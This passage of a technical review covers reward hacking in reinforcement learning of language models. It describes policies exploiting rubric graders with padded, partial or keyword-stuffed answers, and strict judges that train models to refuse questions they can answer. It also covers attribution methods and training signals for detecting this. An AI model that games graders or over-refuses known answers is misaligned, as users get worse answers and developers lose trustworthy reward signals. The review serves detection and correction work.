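|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Training could still improve the policy when the rate was high. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reference reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, even though more than a third of the policy's new credits were wrong. The reference reward then levelled off and ended at 0.360, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. The same paper proposes a way to detect when improvement ends that uses the policy's own probabilities and doesn't need a panel.

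The rates for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. Since this model matches the experts as well as the panel does, some of the credits counted as wrong may be the panel's mistakes. The fact that the rates don't rise is better evidence than their level, because a constant rate of panel errors would still leave a growing exploit visible as a rise.

As a check, the paper scored the policies on HealthBench, using different rubrics, written by physicians, and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing 19% of its gain. The paper's text gives 25%, which doesn't match its table of scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

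Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher reference rewards than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Each of these configurations had only one training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports three runs of a different policy, Qwen3-4B, also trained on medical rubrics. It compares a judge from the training grader's family with a stronger judge on physician-written criteria not used in training. The first judge gave credit and the second refused it on 27.5% of the criteria before training, and on 44% to 46% after training in every run. This measure counts all credits, not just new ones, so its levels aren't comparable with exploitation rates, but the direction is the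 same.

### Why the grader gave wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the grader's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence, without mentioning the topic, about why the grader had been fooled. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
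| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for two warning signs and the answer gives one |
| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to say that a clot is possible, and the answer only recommends a scan |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion asks for an ultrasound and the answer mentions blood tests |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of the three error types was nearly identical. The mix also barely changed between domains or during training. The policies apparently learned to exploit the same weaknesses more often, without finding new kinds. A developer can therefore audit a grader by writing test answers for all three types before training begins.

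The types overlap. In the calf example, an answer that urges same-day care without explaining why meets half of a compound criterion. But Mahmoud and colleagues classify claims that lack a required explanation as a subtype of implicit content. That subtype makes up 16.6% of all cases. Adding it to the compound criteria gives 52.6%, so in over half of the wrong credits the grader accepted only part of what the criterion required. The method may also partly explain why the mix of types stayed stable, because a model sorting failures into a short list of types could easily fit a new trick into an existing one.

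A developer can reduce the most common error by splitting compound criteria into separate ones. The grader then has to check for the explanation, but the policy can still earn credit for urging care without meeting the other criteria.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

The panel uses the grader's rubric, so an exploitation rate of zero would only mean that the panel and the grader apply it in the same way. If no criterion penalises false statements or irrelevant advice, a policy can add both to its responses without any verdict being wrong.

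To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with the starting policy's on 500 prompts. The judges did this once with the rubric and once without it, rating qualities such as factual correctness and conciseness from 1 to 7. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the majority preferred the trained policy 86.3% of the time with the rubric. Without it, the majority preferred the starting policy 82.2% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's table of votes. Its text gives 85.8% and 78.4%.)

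| Quality, rated without the rubric | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. The answers nearly tripled in length and made more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this only as a correlation.

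The judgements without a rubric also reflect how the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The rule is sensible for medicine, but it directly penalises what the policy had learned. On HealthBench prompts, the preference for the starting policy was much weaker, at 57%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reproduces the reversal in medicine and offers another explanation. In its medical runs, the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the separate physician-written criteria, which concern whether the response suits the user's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The paper attributes this to the weighted sum, which lets a policy that misses the crucial decision make up the points on easier criteria. A test before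 training supports this explanation. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, whereas deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper then changed the reward in several ways. The last column shows how much of the 28.1-point loss each change recovered.

| Training reward | Score on the physician criteria | Loss recovered |
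|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | – |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 32% |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on answering what was asked | 34.2 | 29% |
| Rewritten groups with explicit failure conditions | 36.8 | 38% |
| Rewritten groups plus the extra criterion | 43.1 | 61% |

Grouping the criteria and adding a missing one helped by similar amounts, and combining them gave the best result, so the two explanations seem complementary. However, the extra criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so its effect comes partly from training on something close to the test. Length alone explains little of the improvement, since a version of the original training that shortened answers by 42% scored only 27.1.

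Neither explanation implies that every rubric has this effect. In the same paper's writing task, two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained policy, but in science they disagreed. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the extra completeness as worth the length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains that remained when two judges scored without the rubric, though those judges had a correct answer to compare with.

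A comparison without the rubric is best used to find possible omissions from the rubric. Where its verdicts differ from the rubric's, people should read a sample of the disputed answers and decide which fault the rubric fails to penalise. Training methods that only vary the existing criteria can't penalise a fault that the full rubric omits. Yang and colleagues, for example, leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to satisfy with a template but doesn't add the missing criteria.

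### Graders that give one opaque score

A reward model gives a score without any verdicts to count. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which looks for a written rubric that reproduces the reward model's preferences. One language model proposes rubrics. A fixed judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that minimise

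average KL(reward model's preference ‖ judge's preference)

where each preference is the probability that the first answer is better. If the reward model gives 0.9 for some pair, a judge that gives 0.6 adds 0.23 nats and one that gives 0.85 adds only 0.01.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One had learned from a population similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric described concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and included a preference for accepting the user's premise and for a confident tone. The other had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its rubric favoured short, direct answers without invented details. In a separate test on web pages, a reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

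Judges using the learned rubrics agreed with the first reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubrics remove roughly half of the disagreement expected by chance. Even this may overstate their contribution, because any two competent graders agree on easy pairs. A fairer baseline is the same judge with a generic rubric. Disagreement is harmless on pairs that the reward model scores almost equally, but on pairs it scores far apart, disagreement means that the rubric has missed something the model rewards or penalises. The remaining 24% could easily include cases caused by a preference for three spaces between words, like the one that the automated search in the previous section found.

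Agreement also doesn't show that each criterion matters, since rubrics with different wording can agree equally well. A simple test is to delete one criterion and measure agreement again. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether training on an edited version of a learned rubric would remove the unwanted behaviour from the policy.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use a stricter test that involves training. Their method, Obj-Disco, starts from the answers that a policy gave at successive checkpoints. A language model proposes objectives in plain language, such as "increase response length and verbosity", and the method keeps the one that best explains the part of the reward still unexplained. After several rounds, the result is a short weighted list. They then train a new policy on that list and calculate

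Model-Fit = average original reward of the new policy / average original reward of the policy trained on the original grader

Model-Fit exceeded 90% in every setting. It is a ratio of rewards, not of gains, so a high value can overstate how much of the gain the list reproduced. If the starting policy already averages 0.7 and full training reaches 1.0, a policy that learned nothing has a Model-Fit of 70%, and a value of 90% means that the list reproduced two-thirds of the gain. Adding a positive constant to every score would also push the ratio closer to 1 without changing what GRPO learns.

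The result was more modest when people judged similarity. Participants saw an answer from the original trained policy and chose which of four other answers was most similar to it. They chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 35.6% of the time and the untrained model's answer 20.6% of the time.

With a reward model meant to promote helpfulness, the method still found an undesirable objective, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials, while asking a language model once for a complete list of objectives never found one. If trials are independent, three searches would find such an objective at least once about 93% of the time.

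## Tracing learned behaviour back to particular verdicts

A wrong verdict does not always change the policy. If a grader wrongly rejects every answer in a GRPO group, all the advantages are zero and the errors have no effect. Other errors affect only the answers to one training prompt. The exploitation rate measures how often the grader wrongly gives credit, but not which of those verdicts affected what the policy learned. To find that out, a developer has to ask what the policy would have learned if a particular verdict had been different.

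The most direct way is to edit the verdicts and train again:

1. Copy the grader's verdicts on the training prompts into a fixed table, and train a policy on the table instead of the live grader. If the behaviour doesn't reappear, the copy has missed its cause.
2. Change the suspected verdicts and leave the rest alone.
3. Train new policies on both versions of the table, from the same starting policy and with several random seeds.
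4. Compare their behaviour on prompts that neither table contains.

The difference is the causal effect of the edited verdicts as a group.

### A judge that doubted former states

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses this test in a study of 814 training runs. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer gets a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Each standard run trains the policy for 120 GRPO steps on 750 questions, then tests it on about 750 others.

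The graders include an answer key, five open judges about the same size as the policies, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Another grader uses no outside knowledge. It samples 32 answers from the untrained policy and treats the majority answer as correct if at least 20 agree. Otherwise it rewards only "I don't know".

Each open judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct and accepts the answer if that probability is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepts so many wrong answers that policies learn to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until a judge accepted as many of the untrained policy's answers as the answer key did, or only 50% or 35% of them.

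The table shows results for training on PopQA, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works. Yue and Vance used only the questions about the best-known subjects. True reward is the training reward recalculated with verified answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of capitals of former states that each policy knew before training and refused to give afterwards.

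| Grader | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own majority answer | 82.9 | 11% | 9% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 81.0 | 42% | 15% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 88% | 15% (same threshold) |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 98% | 82% |

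Yue and Vance wrote a separate test on the capitals of 270 former states, none of which appeared in training. Llama knew 187 of the answers. Before training, it named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the strictest judge, it answered "I don't know" to that question, though it still answered 99% of the questions about present-day capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still had most of the knowledge.

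The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but the strictest threshold was about 0.98, so it could reject an answer it rated as very likely correct.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, seven say "Rome", which is correct, and one says "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65. If the judge wrongly rejects "Rome", the signs reverse, and training strongly reinforces the refusal.

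### Editing the twelve verdicts

Strictness alone could explain some of the loss. When Yue and Vance trained Llama with the answer key and added enough random rejections to produce the same rate of abstention, Llama still refused 50% of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers.

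| Correct training answers rejected, out of twelve | Unseen capitals refused, Llama | Unseen capitals refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely, at 9% and 54%. But in both policies, every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected.

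The effect was even clearer at the threshold that matched the answer key's leniency. Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at that threshold and again changed only the twelve verdicts. When all twelve answers were accepted, Llama refused an average of 5% of the unseen capitals (0%, 1% and 13% in three runs). When all twelve were rejected, it refused 90% (79%, 93% and 100%). The live judge rejected only six of the twelve at this threshold, and Llama then refused an average of 42%, with single runs between 10% and 68%. The 42% is therefore a better estimate of this judge's effect, since the 90% shows how much refusal the twelve verdicts can cause when all of them are rejections.

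Other edited graders show that which questions a grader rejects matters more than how many. Some rejected entire types of question but no capitals. The policies trained with them abstained on about two-thirds or more of new questions, yet refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another grader rejected as many questions as the Mistral copy but chose them arbitrarily. Llama trained with that grader refused 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones. Llama learned to single out former states only when the grader rejected answers about their capitals and accepted most answers about other capitals.

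The policies also exaggerated the judges' distinctions. A judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policies trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of questions about present-day ones. A judge's error rate on new questions therefore poorly predicts how its policy will behave on them.

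### Which errors spread to new questions

Rewarding a single wrong answer had a much more local effect. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was only 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. The policy had mostly memorised the rewarded answer to each training question.

Yue and Vance checked this with a grader that rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs, so its errors had no pattern that a policy could learn. After training, the grader rewarded 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

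They compared several kinds of error by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions:

| Error | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Rewarding arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rewarding wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Copying a judge's rejections of correct answers | 0.26 |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejecting correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

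A grader's error spreads to new questions when the policy can recognise the pattern behind it from the question or from the form of its own answer. Length is easy to recognise, which helps explain why length bias is so common in training. Accurate verdicts also spread poorly, because the policy can't easily recognise the correct answer to a question it hasn't seen. Training with the answer key, Sonnet or a judge that saw the correct answer fixed only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training on the policy's own majority answers did.

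False rejections can still teach a model to refuse questions generally when they are spread across all kinds of question. On a third dataset, NQ-open, the errors were spread this way, and the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because it compared them with short strings. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Why averages and panels missed the loss

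Accuracy and abstention rate barely change when a policy stops answering a small category of questions. Among the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, Llama knew only 11 capitals of former states. Refusing all of them would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower the true reward by 0.7 points out of 100. In the edited runs at the answer key's leniency, the policies that had lost the category abstained slightly less overall, on 6% of questions instead of 8%. Training with strict judges shifted refusals between categories without increasing the total. Across all three datasets, the resulting policies withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with randomly strict graders at the same abstention rate.

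Grader bias can shrink during training even as the policy gets worse, because the policy stops giving the answers that the grader misjudges. The strict Qwen judge would have rejected 87% of the former-state capitals that the untrained Llama knew, so its bias on those answers was −0.87. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions. The judge's reward and the reference reward for that response are both 0.5, so the bias was within 0.02 of zero. Meanwhile, the reference reward in this category fell from 1 to about 0.51. Developers should therefore measure grader bias by category on the starting policy's answers, then track the reference reward by category during training.

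A panel did not prevent the loss, because its members tended to reject the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The resulting policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. If this panel had been the reference for a single strict judge, V − R would have been close to zero on most of these answers.

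The vote was still better than its members at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With a looser threshold, it would have rejected only two or four of the twelve answers, whereas single judges that rewarded as many wrong answers rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance didn't train with the looser threshold, which might have preserved more of the category.

Yue and Vance recommend collecting the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, scoring them with the judge, and counting rejections by kind of question. The result depends on how the developer groups the questions. When Yue and Vance grouped PopQA questions by type, the judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident correct answers about capitals, the lowest rate of ten types, because most of the training questions concerned familiar countries. But on a new set of questions, mostly about obscure places and former states,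 the policies trained with those judges refused to name 87% of the capitals that Llama had reliably known.

The effect extends beyond capitals. On new questions asking which country a place is in, Llama refused 83% of those whose answers it had reliably known, compared with 42% under random rejections. But both categories involve short factual answers, and the judges' rejections did not cluster by category in an attempt on another refusal task, so the study can't show whether the effect occurs in longer writing.

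### Influence functions for reward models

Editing verdicts works when a developer already suspects a group of them. Each of Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours on one GPU, so editing the verdict on each of the 750 questions in its own run would take about 2,250 hours. Random variation between runs would also hide the effects of most single edits. Data attribution takes less compute because it estimates how each training example affected the result without retraining.

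When the grader is a reward model, attribution can trace its errors to the human comparisons that trained it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, calculate for each comparison d

influence(d) = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_d

where g_d is the gradient of the training loss on that comparison, and g_val is the gradient of the loss on a small trusted validation set. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how easily each combination of parameters can move. A positive influence means that giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss. The full gradients are too large to store for every comparison, so Min and colleagues compress each from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes in a way that roughly preserves dot products.

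Researchers tested the method by reversing labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons. In one experiment they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A reversed comparison had a higher influence than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance is 50%. In the original data, people judged that 47 of the 100 comparisons the method ranked as most harmful had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

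The ranking depends on the validation set. Fifty trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but the detection rate fell to 62% when the validation set came from a different dataset. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights individual comparisons to reduce a reward model's biases. Neither method traces the effect of individual comparisons on the policy that later trains against the reward model.

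### Attribution when the policy creates its own data

Standard influence functions assume a fixed dataset, but a policy in reinforcement learning generates new answers in every round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by analysing one round at a time. They score each record by the dot product of its training gradient and the gradient of a target, such as expected reward. A negative score means the record pushes the policy away from the target. In a simple grid game, many of the most harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign, and removing records with negative scores before an update usually improved that round's result.

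In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) apply a similar filter to language models, discarding answers whose gradients point away from those of human-preferred solutions. In 15 comparisons across five models and three datasets, exact-match accuracy was 3.2 to 12.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. These gains are only indirect evidence for the attribution scores, because the filter also uses validation solutions that ordinary training doesn't.

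Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate effects across several rounds. They ask how some target f, such as expected reward, would change if one training sample had been missing from one update. Their estimator follows the resulting change in the parameters, Δ, through the rest of the run:

1. Start with Δ = (η/b) × g, where g is the sample's loss gradient, η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The original update subtracted this amount, so removing the sample adds it back.
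2. At each later update, subtract (η/b) × HΔ, where H contains the second derivatives of that batch's loss. This accounts for the altered parameters responding differently to the same data.
3. In later rounds, also add BΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the parameter change at the start of the round. The matrix B gives more weight to logged samples that the altered policy would have produced more often, and less to those it would have produced less often.
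4. At the end, take the dot product of Δ with the gradient of f. The result is the estimated effect of removing the sample.

An invented case with one parameter and one update per round illustrates the recursion. Removing a sample initially changes the parameter by 0.2. In each later round, step 2 multiplies the change by 0.9 and step 3 adds 0.05 times the change at the start of that round, so the change is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 after one round and 0.1805 after two. With a target gradient of 0.5, the estimated effect after two rounds is about 0.090, compared with 0.081 without step 3.

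To validate the estimator, Liu and colleagues removed groups of samples, retrained and let the altered policies collect new data. They then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient dot product only | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without step 3 | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

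Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated robots. The estimator clearly beat the simpler method, but correlations near 0.2 are too weak to identify the cause of a behaviour with confidence. The test also covered only two consecutive rounds, so it provides little evidence about whether step 3 can be omitted in a long run.

### Why the estimates get worse over time

Step 3 can reweight only the answers in the original log. If removing one answer would have led the policy to discover a new exploit, the log contains no examples of it, so the estimator can't account for the rewards it would have earned.

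Small errors also compound. In the one-parameter case, if the true multiplier per round is 1.00 and the estimate is 0.95, the estimated change after 100 rounds is only 0.6% of the true one. Hu and colleagues warn that ignoring the policy's effect on later data can produce errors that grow exponentially. A sample's estimated effect can also change sign when more rounds are considered. In a simulated lunar landing, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over one round but helped over several. Their filtering method covers at most five rounds ahead.

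GRPO complicates tracing a verdict further because changing one score changes the group's average and therefore every answer's advantage. Step 1 would have to start from the difference between the group's updates under the original and corrected scores. Liu and colleagues developed their estimator for PPO, a related algorithm, and leave other algorithms to future work.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested existing attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause in GRPO. A small model first learned from ten examples to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Early in reinforcement learning, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the answers that got the bonus and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers had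 no effect.

The attribution methods mostly identified when the policy was learning, rather than which answers taught it the behaviour. Their precision was over four times chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, worked about as well. This is because the bonus created differences in score within groups, and GRPO learns only from groups with such differences.

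Scoring answers individually didn't solve the problem. After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the main method separated answers with the behaviour from those without it in two of three runs. In one of those two, the result fell to near chance on a fresh sample of answers from the same checkpoint. A developer who ran the analysis only once could easily have reported a false success.

Some behaviours can't be traced to a small group of verdicts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several open models and found that much of it was present before preference training, which often changed it little. The first check should therefore be whether the starting policy already shows the behaviour. Even when preference training contributes, the cause may be spread across the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive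 Preference Optimization* (2026) used an attribution method to remove 60,000 DPO training examples, and sycophancy did not fall. In the method's original test, on a different behaviour, removing 30,000 examples had reduced that behaviour by 63%.

Attribution scores are therefore most useful for choosing which verdicts to edit. A developer can group the highest-ranked verdicts by category, correct one group, and retrain with several seeds. As a control, the developer can do the same with an equally large group of unrelated verdicts. Yue and Vance's test at the answer key's level of leniency needed only six runs, or about 18 GPU-hours.

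## Warning signs that need no reference

Reference scores are expensive, and for some tasks nobody can supply good ones. Even the exploitation rate, which avoids human labels, requires verdicts from three frontier models at every checkpoint. With a cheaper signal, a developer could monitor the whole run and use reference scores only for suspicious checkpoints. The data that training already produces is the obvious place to look for such a signal.

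### What the training data can reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a grader that passes or fails each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are to accept some wrong ones. The proxy reward V is then the share of answers that the grader accepts. If a fraction q of the accepted answers is wrong, the reference reward and the grader bias are

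R = V(1 − q), and B = Vq

They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises V fastest. This removes sampling noise and means that V never falls. The reference reward falls while the proxy reward rises whenever

V × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of V)

The left side is the loss of correct answers as errors make up a larger share of what the grader accepts, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers overall. Suppose V is 0.60 and q is 0.30, so R is 0.42. If training raises V to 0.61 and q to 0.32, R falls to about 0.415, but the training log shows only the rise in V.

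To explain why q grows, Moya and colleagues divide answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more common. The log-odds of an accepted answer being wrong, log[q/(1 − q)], then change at the rate

V(1 − V) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

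They call the dot product leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. The term multiplied by q is never negative and grows as accepted errors become more common, so exploitation can reinforce itself.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable parameter per group. The rate is then (1 − V)(e − c), where e is the share of accepted errors and c is the share of correct answers, so accepted errors gain on correct answers if they are already more common. Suppose 10% of answers are correct, 30% are accepted errors and 60% are rejected. Both accepted groups grow at first because they replace rejected answers. But at 10% correct, 80% accepted errors and 10% rejected, correct answers become rarer. Under the first section's formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers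 would stay fixed.

In simulations of a simple choice problem, the result also depended on the starting point. The reference reward fell throughout when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were wrong.

### Why the log cannot guarantee a warning

The same grader could be used in two worlds, one where every answer it accepts is correct and one where some of them are wrong. If training starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices in both, the policy samples the same answers, the grader gives the same verdicts, and the updates are identical. The logs then match exactly, even if they include every parameter and gradient, so an alarm computed from the log goes off in both worlds or in neither.

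Moya and colleagues prove two further limits in a similar way. Even if a developer knows that some accepted answers are wrong, no rule based on the log can guarantee the right label for any particular accepted answer. No adjustment based on the log, such as a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the same log could have arisen with the correct answers and accepted errors swapped.

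These results rule out guarantees that hold regardless of what the correct answers are, but warnings may still be useful on particular tasks, where a developer usually knows something about what a correct answer looks like. A monitor that works must use such knowledge, so it is worth asking where the knowledge behind any proposed signal comes from.

### Correcting training with audited answers

The most direct source is to check some of the accepted answers. Moya and colleagues use these labels to correct training as well as to measure it. Let g be the gradient of the proxy reward and h the gradient of the probability of the accepted errors that the audit found. Their projected audit correction adds

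u = −λ × [h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) × g]

to each update, where λ sets its strength. The term −h makes the audited errors less likely. Subtracting the part of h that lies along g ensures that the correction doesn't slow the immediate rise in the proxy reward. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

For example, suppose that without the correction, accepted errors would rise at a rate of 1.2 and correct answers would fall at 0.2, so V would rise at 1.0. If the correction reduces the rate for errors by 2.0, errors fall at 0.8 and correct answers rise at 1.8, while V still rises at 1.0. The guarantee requires the audit to cover every accepted error the policy produces, but a partial audit can also work if the errors it finds point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

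Moya and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when it covered a random quarter of them.

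The result is striking, but the task suited the method. It had one main exploit, so a sample of errors closely resembled the rest, and initial training had already taught the policy to use it. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers also takes a lot of labelling. A run with a million accepted answers would need 250,000 audited answers, which at the prices in the how-to study would cost about $540 with GPT 5 as the auditor and $4.5 million with three human raters per answer. Because the audit labels now influence training, the developer still needs a separate reference to measure the result.

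### The self-internalization gap

Every rubric-based run has another source of knowledge about correct answers, the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues use it in a signal that needs neither the grader nor a panel. They compare how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't.

1. At a checkpoint, put the rubric in the policy's system prompt, with an instruction to follow the criteria without mentioning them. Sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
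2. For each answer, calculate the policy's average log-probability per token with the rubric still in the prompt.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answer.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and take the mean over all the answers.

The result is the self-internalization gap. It is normally negative, because an answer written to fit a rubric is less likely when the policy can't see the rubric. Suppose the averages are −0.50 with the rubric and −0.80 without it, so the gap is −0.30. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.65 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.15, because the policy now writes more as it would if it could see the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the same checkpoint with and without the rubric, so it doesn't measure distance from the starting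 policy.

In all four main runs, two with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and two with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap correlated with the panel's reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training grader's own scores peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so they gave no reason to stop.

The peaks are better evidence than the correlations, since any two curves that rise during training will be correlated. But the peaks are a real test only in the runs graded by GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B, the reference reward was still near its highest at the end, so a signal that simply kept rising would have matched it too. Two runs with larger policies, also graded by GPT-4o-mini, add some support. The gap peaked at the same step as the reference reward for the 14-billion-parameter policy and 75 steps early for the 32-billion one. Across the three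 policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint that the training grader scored highest.

The gap could also close for the wrong reason, if the policy got worse at following the rubric when shown it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two GPT-4o-mini runs by having the panel score answers written with the rubric in view. These scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training in medicine, and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the pattern either, because length grew most in the GPT-4o-mini runs, where the gap stopped closing.

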